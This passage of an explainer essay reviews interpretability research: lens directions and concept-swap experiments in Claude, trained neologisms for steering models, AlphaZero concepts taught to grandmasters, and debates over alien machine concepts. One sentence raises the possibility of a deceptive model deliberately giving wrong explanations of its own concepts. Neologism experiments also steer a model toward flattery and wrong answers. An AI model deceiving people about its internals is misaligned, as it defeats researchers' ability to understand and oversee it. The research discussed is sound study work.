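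Several directions can represent one broad idea, so the figure of 25 is not a count of separate concepts. After the model reads "shark", for example, the list also contains "whale", "fish" and "ocean". When the model reads a long list of unrelated words, only about six of them appear near the top of the lens's lists at any one point, even counting every middle layer. At a single layer, only one or two do.

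### Small changes with large effects

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the word-linked part affects the model's answers or is only a by-product of processing elsewhere. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "soccer" just before the model answered. When they replaced the "soccer" direction with the one for "rugby", the model answered "rugby".

This doesn't show that the word-linked part is special, because a concept might be represented in several places that all affect the answer. So the researchers also found a direction for each concept without using the lens. For rugby, they would record the activation after the prompt "Tell me about rugby" and subtract the average for 100 other concepts. They then approximated this direction as a sum of 16 lens directions, and this sum was its word-linked part. It accounted for a median of only 6–7% of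 the variance in the concept's representation.

They repeated the swap with each part separately, at the same strength, and counted how often the new item reached the model's top five outputs. A second experiment used questions with an unstated middle step. For "the number of legs on the animal that spins webs", the model has to identify a spider before it can answer "8". Replacing "spider" with "ant" changes the answer to "6". This time they counted how often the answer that matched the swap became the model's first choice.

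| What the researchers swapped | New item in the top five | New answer to a two-step question |
|---|---|---|
| Pure lens directions | 88% | 60% |
| The word-linked part of the concept | 59% | 61% |
| The rest of the concept | 5% | 28% |
| The rest, with the word-linked part held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The first experiment favors the lens, whose directions come from measuring what makes the model output each token and so should be good at changing its output. The second is more convincing because the model never outputs "spider" or "ant". Swapping the animals also took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model identifies the animal first and then uses it to work out the number. This makes it less likely that the swap worked only because the direction for "ant" already contains some of the direction for "6".

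The rest of the concept had some effect on two-step questions, but this effect nearly disappeared when the researchers kept the word-linked part from changing (last row of the table). It seems that later layers can use the rest of a concept to restore its word-linked part, which then affects the answer.

The same swap of lens directions, from France to China, changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent, but this was one of the better cases. Across 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded at normal strength and 101 at double strength. Swaps of number words failed especially often. The model may do small calculations outside the word-linked part, or it may represent numbers in directions that don't match those for the number tokens.

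### What a model can do without the word-linked part

Gurnee and colleagues also suppressed the word-linked part during a range of tasks. They removed the ten strongest lens directions at each token across a band of layers, except those for tokens the model was about to output.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 could still write fluently. Even when the researchers used the widest band of layers, it was about as good as before at recognising the sentiment of a text, judging whether sentences were grammatical, answering multiple-choice questions and finding answers in a passage. But its accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. It also became worse than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 at summarising, translating, completing analogies, decoding a simple cipher and writing sonnets.

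The difference between these groups of tasks isn't entirely clear. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research, lists simple factual recall among the tasks that don't involve the word-linked part. But the model also did worse than Haiku on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions without answer options. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they can't predict which tasks will need the word-linked part. The summary also describes the experiment as deleting the word-linked part entirely, which overstates what the researchers removed.

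Their experiment with a Spanish passage is easier to interpret. The researchers replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. To do that, it must have used information about the language that the swap did not change.

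Information can also become linked to words only when a task requires it. Claude can continue a text whose lines are all about the same length, which requires keeping track of the number of characters. The lens showed no numbers while Claude did this, but when the researchers asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared and Claude gave a correct answer, such as 46. A model may therefore be using information that the lens shows no word for, and may even be able to report it when asked.

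The paper's title refers to global workspace theory, which says that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. The findings about which information is linked to words don't depend on whether the comparison with consciousness is a good one. Anthropic invited experts in neuroscience, philosophy and interpretability to comment on the comparison and the work's wider implications. It also released code and a demonstration for open models, so other researchers can test the lens.

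### Why 70% and 7% do not conflict

The autoencoder's figure of about 70% and the lens's figures of less than 10% measure different things, so they can't be compared as estimates of how much of an activation can be put into words.

The lens figure of less than 10% is how much a sum of about 25 fixed directions explains, after subtracting what random directions would explain. The 6–7% figure is for the representation of a single concept, not a whole activation. Both figures come mainly from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The autoencoder's 60–80% comes from other models, and was measured on rescaled activations without subtracting a random baseline.

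The most important difference is what turns the words back into numbers. The lens can only add up directions, while the reconstructor is built from the model itself and can use everything the model learned in training. Someone who knows the *Mona Lisa* well could draw a recognisable copy after hearing only its name, but most of the information in the drawing would come from memory. Similarly, the reconstructor can start from "a recipe in French that breaks off in the middle of a word" and fill in much of what the model normally represents when it reads such a text. A person can't do this. The 60–80% therefore measures how well the description identifies the activation for a copy of the model, and people may understand much less of the activation from the same description.

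The lens can also understate how much words can describe. "The last word is a plural noun" is a clear English sentence, but a model that has just read a plural noun isn't necessarily ready to say "plural". Gurnee and colleagues found that dictionary features outside the word-linked part mostly concern syntax and other low-level bookkeeping. People can describe at least some of these features, even though the lens has no word for them.

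As with dictionaries, neither figure measures importance. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first is either 10 or −10 and has no effect on the answer, while the second is either 1 or −1 and determines whether the model answers yes or no. If each number takes its two values equally often and independently of the other, the variances are 100 and 1. A description of only the first number would explain 99% of the variance but wouldn't help predict the answer, while a description of only the second would explain 1% and always predict the answer correctly.

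In the swap tests, a less extreme case of the same thing, 6–7% of a concept's variance affected the model's answers far more than the other 93% or so. The rest of an activation can still matter. The model wrote fluent Spanish without relying on the direction for "Spanish", so it must have used something else. Which part matters depends on what people want to explain.

### Concepts that are not single tokens

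Ordinary words seem to work best for concepts that a model is about to report or use in a chain of reasoning. Even there, the lens can only identify concepts that are single tokens. A "prompt injection", for example, is text meant to trick a model into following someone else's instructions. The lens shows it as "prompt" and "injection", and people have to notice that the two tokens belong together. Gurnee and colleagues have begun to develop directions for longer phrases.

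A list of tokens also leaves out how concepts are related. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could mean that a spider has eight legs or that there are eight spiders. The autoencoder can state these relations in full sentences, but people then have to work out which sentences are true.

At some points, the lens's top tokens make no sense to the researchers. They don't know whether these tokens reflect noise, a concept without a single-token name, or something meaningful that they don't recognise.

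Some evidence also suggests that the model's own directions don't quite match its tokens. Gurnee and colleagues measured how strongly the next layer amplifies different directions. In some of the earlier middle layers, the dictionary features most closely aligned with the word-linked part were amplified even more than the lens directions. The researchers suspect these features are closer to the concepts the model uses, because they don't have to correspond to single tokens.

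## Can new words let people learn a machine's concepts?

People often invent a word, such as "doomscrolling", when they need to talk about something that has no name. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim propose creating such neologisms for concepts that people and AI models do not share.

A new word could help people tell a model what they want, or help them learn a concept from a model. So far, researchers have mostly tested whether models can learn new words from people, with good results. The best evidence that people can learn concepts from a machine comes from a chess study that didn't use new words.

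### The case for new words

Hewitt and colleagues start from the premise that people and models have different concepts, even when the concepts seem the same. In 2017, for example, OpenAI researchers found a neuron whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". A new label such as "sentiment-M", with M for machine, would remind people that the network probably doesn't group texts exactly as they would. Researchers like finding human-like concepts in networks, and a familiar label makes it easy to stop looking for differences. The name "Golden Gate Bridge feature" can mislead in this way, because the feature also responds to other bridges and monuments.

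The new words would need a useful level of detail. People would almost never reuse a word for the exact position of the chairs around someone's table, while "thing" fits nearly everything and so conveys little. Hewitt and colleagues want words between these extremes, which convey more about a model than its inputs and outputs do but less than a full account of its calculations. People could also combine such words with ordinary language, so someone who knew what a model counts as "good-M" could ask for short good-M answers.

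People can have a name for a concept without understanding it, as Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge. They borrow an idea from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who thought people learn best from tasks that are slightly too hard to do alone but possible with help. A new word can refer to a concept far beyond anyone's understanding, but it is likely to teach people a concept only if that concept is close to what they already know.

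### Are new words necessary?

One objection is that new words are unnecessary because people can combine the ones they have. Hewitt and colleagues grant that a long description may always be possible, but reply that it would slow communication. Without the word "house", people would have to describe a house every time they mentioned one, and they couldn't form words like "houseboat" and "courthouse".

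This reply fits the earlier evidence on short names, though people may still need the long description to learn the name. The position paper quotes Wittgenstein's remark that the limits of his language are the limits of his world. Taken literally, the remark conflicts with the admission that ordinary language may be able to describe any concept.

Ordinary words can also work well as instructions to a model. In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) taught the open model Mistral 7B one new word for answers under 50 words and another for answers suited to children. For short answers, the new word produced 95.5% of the intended change and a plain English instruction produced 94.8%. For child-friendly answers, the new word produced 69.2% and the instruction 85.7%. This comparison favours English, since the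 researchers used those same instructions to generate the answers that defined the new words.

Hewitt and colleagues found a case where a new word worked better than plain English. They asked Google's Gemma for answers of 400–600 or 600–1,000 words. Its answers were never the requested length when they asked in English, but often were when they used a word trained for the purpose. English can already express "at least 600 words", so the trained word overcame a weakness in the model rather than a gap in English.

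Another objection is that a complete map of a model's circuits and features, with the function of each, would explain everything the model does. Hewitt and colleagues reply that this approach doesn't scale to larger models, and that researchers have mapped every connection in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* but still don't properly understand the worm. The comparison is weak because a wiring diagram shows which cells are connected, while the proposed map would also show what each part does. Scale is the more serious problem. Even if researchers could complete the map, people can relate only about four chunks at once, so they would need a summary of it, and the groups of parts in that summary would need names.

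One could also object that abstraction is a flaw and that the goal should be an exact account of the mechanism. Hewitt and colleagues ask which account would count as exact, since one could describe the network's layers, its individual units, the code, the chip or even the atoms in the chip. This is a good reply, but it shows only that people need abstraction, which existing words can often provide, as in "it sorts the list".

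Together, the replies make a good case that new words would be useful. They don't establish the position paper's title, *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, because they leave open the possibility that people could understand AI slowly, through long descriptions. (The paper also rejects the idea that human and machine concepts will converge as models improve, which is a separate question.)

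### Teaching a word to a frozen model

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) turned the idea into a method and tested it systematically in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. A language model first looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. The researchers add one token for the new word and train only its embedding, so the model behaves exactly as before whenever the word is absent.

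The training examples give the word its meaning. Each one contains a question, such as "How do I get promoted?", followed by a request for an answer of the new kind, along with one answer that shows the intended concept and one typical of the model. Training adjusts the word's embedding to make the first answer more likely.

The researchers tried this on a small Gemma model with seven concepts, using 700 questions for training and another 100 for testing. They measured how much of the intended change in behaviour the word produced:

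share of change = (score with the word − usual score) / (score of training answers − usual score)

For example, the model's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training answers for the "single-sentence" concept averaged 1.2. The new word closed 98% of this difference, shortening the model's answers to an average of about two sentences.

The researchers then asked the model for synonyms of each new word and put twelve open questions to it about the word's meaning, such as what kinds of responses the word describes. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, turned its answers to the questions into one long description. To test a synonym or description, the researchers put it in the prompt in place of the new word and measured the change in behaviour again, a method they call plug-in evaluation.

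| Concept | New word | Long description | First synonym | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 23% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% | 24% |
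| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% | 39% |

The new word worked almost perfectly for every concept except long answers. Single synonyms did much worse, and one concept, single-sentence answers, raised the first synonym's average from 15% to 25%. The long descriptions did almost as well as the new words, which somewhat supports the objection that existing words are enough, at least for simple concepts like these.

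A description can score well on plug-in evaluation without being accurate. The test checks whether the description affects the model's behaviour in a similar way to the new word, and two different concepts can have similar effects on a single score. The description for wrong answers scored 127%, but it contained instructions to reply with things like a random word or a string of random characters, and to include misspellings. Those instructions would produce wrong answers whatever the new word meant.

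People also chose all seven concepts, so they knew what the words were supposed to mean before the model was trained on them. The experiment shows that people can teach a model a word and that the model can sometimes describe what it has learned, but not that people can learn a concept from a model. The later uses of trained words that Africa and Holmes (2026) list in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* are also for steering models and giving them skills rather than teaching people.

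Two smaller experiments involved concepts that came from a model. In one, for the position paper, the researchers had Gemma score its own answers, then trained a word for the kind of answer it scored highly. When they used this word to ask for "extremely good" answers, Gemma scored them 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not good" ones. One "extremely good" tiramisu recipe was effusive, while the "extremely not good" response refused to give a recipe. This suggests that Gemma gives high scores to rich language and low scores to refusals, but people can say that in plain English. The researchers didn't test whether the new word helped anyone predict Gemma's scores.

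In the later paper, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues trained a new word for answers that Gemini would rate as more probable than a reference answer. People chose this criterion but would struggle to tell which answers meet it. Gemma met it 67% of the time with the new word, compared with 28% when given five examples instead. Gemma learned a concept from Gemini, but the experiment didn't measure what any person learned.

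### Words that mean something only to machines

In an informal experiment, the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of the word it had learned for single-sentence answers, and one of its suggestions was "lack". They then added "Give me a lack answer" to ordinary questions, without the trained word. Gemma's recipe for tiramisu became "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The average answer shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8.

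The same request cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's median answer from 37 sentences to four. Hewitt and colleagues call words like this machine-only synonyms because they affect models in ways people wouldn't expect. A person might guess that a "lack answer" is missing something, but probably not that it should be brief. The Gemini result suggests that the effect isn't limited to one model, although Google made both models and may have trained them in similar ways.

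"Lack" produced about 65% of the intended change. Of the other words Gemma generated for the same concept, "text" produced 60% and "record" produced none. So an odd noun in that position doesn't always shorten answers, but the effect may not be very specific to "lack" either.

Some of the other strange synonyms may reflect how training began more than what the new words came to mean. Before training, the researchers gave each new word the embedding of an existing one, using "accurate" for the three concepts about length and "single" for the other four. Gemma's synonyms for the word meaning short answers were "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical". For the word that makes it overuse "like", they were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". These look more like synonyms of the starting words than of the concepts.

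When Park and colleagues asked Mistral to describe child-friendly answers using the new word, it sometimes produced even stranger words, such as "Mutexpoitary" and "Poornessily". They suspect that these were failed attempts to output the new word itself, which had rarely appeared in the answers the model had been shown. A strange word from a model may therefore be an output error rather than the name of a strange concept.

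A machine-only synonym such as "lack" can mislead people more than an unfamiliar word such as "good-M" would. Readers know they need to find out what "good-M" means, but they will probably assume they already understand "lack".

### Finding new concepts in AlphaZero

A machine concept is one that a model uses and people do not yet have. To test whether people can learn one, researchers need a model that has learned something people haven't. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be read from its network, even though it trained on no human games.

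Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for unfamiliar concepts. AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations with its network. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with clearly worse ones from the same search. At each step, they recorded the network's activations, z, and looked for a direction v for which the score v · z was higher in the preferred continuation than in the worse ones. For plans meant to prevent something, such as the loss of a piece, they looked for a direction whose score was lower in the preferred continuation. They favoured directions that used as few of the activations as possible.

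Each direction was a candidate concept. To illustrate it, the researchers collected other positions in which AlphaZero's preferred continuation fitted the same pattern. If a direction stood for making one's pieces more active, the examples would be positions where AlphaZero's preferred continuation makes its pieces more active than the alternatives do.

They used two methods to find concepts that might be new to people. They started from positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, which favours concepts that it learned late in training. Then they checked how well each direction could be reconstructed from AlphaZero's activations on human games and on its own games:

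novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games

They kept a concept only if this was positive for every number of basic directions they used in the reconstruction. This criterion tests whether a concept is better represented in AlphaZero's games than in human ones, which isn't quite the same as testing whether people have the concept, since grandmasters could understand a plan they rarely play.

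The researchers also wanted concepts that could be taught. Their student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the positions for a concept. They trained it on some of the positions and tested it on others. Students learned much more from examples of a concept than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. This test removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts, and the novelty test removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving less than 2% of the original set.

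Many of the rejected candidates were probably familiar concepts or tricks that worked in only one position. Even so, the people in the study saw only concepts that another network had learned from a small set of examples, so their results can't show what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn.

### What four grandmasters learned

Schut and colleagues recruited four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each received puzzles for three or four concepts, usually four puzzles per concept, and tried to find the best move. They then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred continuations. Finally, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

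| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it to a different square, where it tempted Black to attack it with a pawn, and then moved it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour takes an extra move, but the pawn's advance weakens the defence of Black's king. White can later sacrifice the queen, the most valuable piece, for a long-term advantage. The same sacrifice loses if the pawn hasn't moved. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before studying AlphaZero's play, and two of four afterwards.

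Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. On average, players solved 0.85 more puzzles per concept. The study reports a standard error of 0.12 for this gain, but its own counts (eight rises, three ties and two falls, adding up to 11 extra puzzles) imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The average gain is then less than three standard errors above zero, rather than about seven, so it is still some evidence of improvement but far less conclusive.

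The bigger problem is that the study reports no control group for the grandmasters, although it compared the network students with a group that learned from random positions. The grandmasters may have learned the specific concepts, or they may have realised that AlphaZero's solutions tend to be counterintuitive and started looking for counterintuitive moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility but think it is less likely because grandmasters routinely look for such moves anyway. They assigned puzzles to the two tests at random, so the second set is unlikely to have been systematically easier.

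The scores could also understate what the players learned. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), the study's preprint, reports that grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments on the second test but chose another. The researchers suspect that the players had learned the concept but fell back on familiar strategies. This is plausible, though strong players consider many moves that they have good reason to reject.

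Hewitt and colleagues cite this study as a successful case of teaching people new concepts from a machine. Schut and colleagues, who ran it, more cautiously call it a proof of concept. I think the study makes it more likely than not that people can learn some machine concepts, but it had only four players and no control group, so it can't settle the question.

The study also doesn't show whether new words help, because the grandmasters learned only from examples and never saw names for the concepts. Schut and colleagues describe this as a way round the need for a shared language. When they try to put the concepts into words themselves, they use ordinary chess terms and warn that these oversimplify. They suggest that a truly new concept may need a new term.

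### Models as teachers

The grandmasters could study AlphaZero's moves but couldn't ask it questions. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that language models should teach people through conversation. The model would track what a person knows and finds confusing, and adapt its explanations to that person. In one hypothetical example, a chess model introduces a concept under a made-up name, "super_chess_37", designs puzzles for it and answers the player's questions. This would combine new words with the kind of examples the grandmasters had, but the paper doesn't include an experiment with people.

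It does suggest a good way to test whether someone has learned a concept. The person predicts whether the concept applies to new cases, and researchers compare the predictions with what the model does. For example, someone who has learned that a model gives flowery answers higher scores should be able to predict which of two new answers it will score higher. But the test can mislead if the cases are poorly chosen. If the flowery answer in each pair is also the longer one, someone who thinks the model scores long answers higher will get a perfect score too.

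A model may also explain its own concepts poorly. Kim and colleagues compare models to native speakers, who form correct sentences but often can't explain the grammar. A deceptive model might deliberately give wrong explanations. Kim and colleagues suggest that researchers could question a model while changing its activations and check whether its explanations fit the changes, but they think inspecting a model's internals directly is better for high-stakes safety work.

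*Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) tested whether explanations generated with a language model could teach people a strategy for choosing the most informative examples to learn from. Comparison groups either received short explanations written by experts or had to work out the strategy for themselves. Participants practised on electrical circuits and then tried to apply the strategy in two related domains. The generated explanations "do not yet suffice" to teach the strategy, according to the paper's full title. Experts already understood this strategy well enough to explain it, so a concept that no person has yet would probably be harder to teach.

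## Are some machine concepts beyond human understanding?

The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's play solved more puzzles afterwards, so people can probably learn some machine concepts. Others might be impossible for anyone to learn, but a failed lesson wouldn't prove this, because the teacher may have explained the concept badly.

### Missing concepts and alien ones

The stock of human concepts keeps changing. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, gives the example of the smartphone, a concept that nobody had a hundred years ago and every child now learns. He calls a concept human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. Other concepts, such as those of quantum mechanics, take years of study. So people's lack of a concept is only weak evidence that they couldn't learn it.

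In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call a machine concept alien if it matters to the model's computation and people could never understand it. They also describe alien concepts as "effectively untranslatable" into human ones, but that is a weaker condition, because people might still learn an untranslatable concept from examples. Children learn what "red" means by seeing red things, not by translating the word into concepts they already have.

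Understanding also comes in degrees. Freiesleben describes a child who can add positive numbers but gets stuck when one is negative. The child has partly learned addition, and people might similarly learn part of a machine concept.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose two versions of what they call the principle of explanatory optimism. The strong version is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence, provided that its knowledge falls within some "explanatory complexity class". The weak version is that people can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi present the principle as a conjecture and don't argue that it is true. They do argue that mechanistic interpretability depends on it, because researchers can't explain a model if most of its concepts are beyond human understanding, but this dependence is not evidence for the principle.

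Neither version can be tested yet, because nobody has defined the complexity class. If the class includes only intelligences that people can understand, the strong version is true by definition. If it includes every possible intelligence, the strong version is an extremely bold claim. The weak version also needs a measure of "most". Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest variance explained, but people could understand "most" of a model by this measure and still miss the small part that determines its answers.

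### The argument from universal computers

The physicist David Deutsch argued in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity* that people can understand anything that can be explained. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say their principle is closely analogous to his view.

Deutsch compares people to universal computers, which can run any program that any other computer can run. A phone is slower than a supercomputer and has less memory, but with enough time and storage it could do the same calculations. Deutsch thinks people can similarly explain anything that any other thinker could. An AI might think faster than a person or keep more in mind, but people can make up for this with time, writing and computers of their own. He also thinks that believing in things no person could ever explain is much like believing in magic.

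Anyone who can add and multiply could, in principle, carry out every step of a language model's calculations by hand. Producing one token with a model of seven billion weights takes roughly seven billion multiplications. At ten seconds each, without breaks, these would take about 2,200 years. But someone who finished them would know only what the next token is, and would understand why the model produced it no better than someone who had run the model on a computer.

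In 1980, the philosopher John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. The answers are good, but the person doesn't understand them.

Deutsch's claim is about explanations, and he doesn't say that following the steps is enough for understanding. But the theory of computation establishes only that one computer can reproduce what another computes. To conclude that one mind can understand what another understands, he also needs the premise that people can always break an explanation into pieces small enough to follow and then put the pieces together.

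People can often understand an argument without holding all of it in mind at once. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. They used a computer to check well over a thousand cases. Mathematicians can understand the proof's strategy and check any single case, although nobody can keep all the cases in mind. Some mathematicians still complained that the proof didn't show them *why* four colours are enough.

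A machine concept could be harder to break up. Suppose a model groups cases by adding up 1,000 weak cues, each with its own weight, and checking whether the total passes a threshold. Suppose also that no shorter rule gives nearly the same results. A person with a spreadsheet could apply this rule to any case without error. But people can relate only about four chunks at a time, so nobody could see how the cues together make a particular case qualify. People can therefore understand this concept if understanding only means applying it correctly, but not if it means seeing how everything fits together.

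### The argument from other animals

Rats will never understand prime numbers, however well we train them. Humans are animals too, so there are probably things we can't understand either.

Two philosophers developed versions of this argument. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), Jerry Fodor argued that the structure of the human mind probably limits which ideas people can have, and he called such limits epistemic boundedness. Colin McGinn's *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989) introduced the term "cognitive closure". A mind is cognitively closed to something if it can never form the concepts needed to understand it. McGinn thought that people are closed to whatever connects the brain with consciousness. He didn't think the connection was magical, since a different kind of mind might understand it easily. This answers Deutsch's charge about magic, because something can have an explanation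 that humans are unable to understand.

People can ask about almost anything, but that doesn't guarantee they can understand the answers. McGinn's own example is a question people have asked for centuries. This weakens the obvious reply that people differ from rats, which have no language, writing or science and can't even ask what a prime number is.

The animal argument makes it plausible that human understanding has some limit. It doesn't show where the limit is or whether any AI model has concepts beyond it. Language models learn largely from text that people wrote, so people probably already have many of the models' concepts.

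It would also be hard to confirm that a concept is alien. Even after a hundred failed lessons, the next one might succeed, and one success is enough to show that people can learn the concept.

### Do different minds end up with the same concepts?

If the structure of the world leads learners to certain concepts, people and machines should end up with similar ones. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth calls a version of this idea the natural abstraction hypothesis. A litre of air contains an enormous number of molecules, but temperature, pressure and a few other quantities are enough to predict nearly everything about how it affects things far away. Wentworth hypothesises that most of the world can be summarised this way, and that very different minds would find the same summaries. In a 2023 review, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner found gaps between the theorems Wentworth had proved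 and the hypothesis.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar proposal, supported by experiments, that neural networks with different designs, goals and kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. One reason it gives is that a model that has to do many tasks has fewer workable ways of representing the world than a model with only one. It also suggests that larger models should be better at finding the best representation, and that networks in general should prefer simple solutions.

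Huh and colleagues tested this by comparing models that process only images with models that process only text, using 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. For each image, they found the ten other images that a vision model represents most similarly. They then found the ten other captions that a language model represents as most similar to that image's caption, and counted how many of the ten neighbours matched. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the highest agreement was only 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten (a score of 0.16 out of 1), compared with about 0.1 neighbours by chance. The researchers leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

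Several later studies question how much this shows. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger networks can look more similar even when they have nothing in common. Wider networks have more dimensions, which raises some similarity scores by chance. Deeper networks have more layers, so researchers who report only the best-matching pair of layers are more likely to find a high score by chance.

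Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the captions so that they no longer matched the images, measuring the similarity scores again, and counting only similarity above that level. The correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models then fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on a measure that compares the overall pattern of similarities, but stayed at about 0.85 on the nearest-neighbour measure. They conclude that models are becoming more alike in which things they place close together, but not in how far apart they place them.

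Even the agreement about neighbours may be coarse. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) looked for neighbours among 15 million images and captions instead of 1,024, and the agreement score fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a small set, both kinds of model may match a car with other cars because nothing closer is available. In a large set, the vision model may find cars in the same pose, while the language model finds captions about the same model of car. Koepke and colleagues conclude that image and text models share broad categories but organise the details differently.

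Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, dispute parts of both criticisms. An item's ten nearest neighbours are much closer to it in a set of 15 million than in a set of 1,024, so the larger set is a stricter test, which explains at least part of the fall in the score. When the number of neighbours grows in proportion to the set, the score is nearly stable. They also show that correcting the best score across all layers, as Gröger and colleagues did, can remove a trend that remains when one compares fixed layers. They consider it an open question whether the overall pattern converges.

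Much of this dispute is about what counts as having the same representation. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that nobody can assess the platonic hypothesis until its supporters specify this. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence for convergence as overwhelming, but finds no consensus on what the models are converging to. Image and text models probably come to share broad categories, but that is only mild evidence against alien concepts, which are more likely to be in finer distinctions. For example, a model could group sharks together as people do, but sort them within that group in ways that nobody understands.

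These experiments also compare models with one another rather than with people. Huh and colleagues do cite some evidence about people, such as the finding that distances between colours in models trained on text closely mirror how people perceive them. But they acknowledge that researchers often try to make AI mimic human reasoning, which could make models human-like even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. They also expect convergence only in systems that do many tasks, since a specialised system may do better with shortcuts. And if all capable models converged on a concept that people lack, their agreement would not make the concept easier for people to understand.

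### Where models differ from people

Models that represent a problem similarly might still solve it differently. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared language models from eight families on 800 reasoning problems. They divided each model at the layer where a probe could first predict whether the model's answer would be right. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' similarity averaged 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it.

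This fits the idea that models process questions similarly but compute answers differently. In a separate comparison, however, untrained models with random weights scored 0.864 against each other, while trained models scored 0.612. High similarity on this measure is therefore weak evidence that models have learned the same concepts.

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) directly compare a chess model's representations with human concepts. The model is an 18-layer transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and it plays at grandmaster level without searching through possible continuations. The researchers took positions that experts had labelled with six strategic concepts, such as control of the centre and knight outposts (squares where a knight is hard to drive away). They then trained probes to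 predict from the model's activations whether a concept applied.

The probes were right up to 85% of the time in the early layers, but typically only 50–65% of the time by layer 15. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time if half the positions had the concept. Lomasov and colleagues describe the deeper layers as drifting toward "alien representations".

They also tested the probes on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting positions, which makes memorised openings useless. Probes trained on ordinary chess did worse there, and the researchers take this as a sign that the model relies on memorised patterns. They describe the drop as 10–20%, but their results show drops of about 1 to 12 percentage points. The probes may also have learned patterns specific to ordinary chess, even if the model's concepts are more general.

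The study looked for six human concepts and mostly failed to find them in the deeper layers, but this doesn't show that those layers contain concepts people can't understand. They could be using other human concepts, such as a threat to win a piece. The model's task is to choose a move, so it may discard information about the centre once it has used it. The information might also still be there in a form the probes can't detect. The most flexible of the three kinds of probe, which used the activations for the whole position, generally did worst. This suggests that the probes' scores depend on more than what the model represents.

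Image classifiers provide better evidence that models use concepts people don't. Changes to an image that are too small for people to notice can make a classifier mistake a panda for a gibbon. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that many of the patterns behind such mistakes are useful for classifying ordinary images. They changed images slightly so that a classifier would mistake, say, a dog for a cat, gave each image the mistaken label, and trained a new classifier on them. The labels looked wrong to people, but the new classifier did much better than chance on ordinary images, so it must have learned patterns that distinguish cats from dogs.

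Freiesleben gives the example of a texture typical of sweaters. It is a good clue that something is a sweater, but people don't use it, probably because other features are more predictive and easier to recognise from a distance. He speculates that, judged by prediction alone, the useful concepts people don't use probably far outnumber the ones they do.

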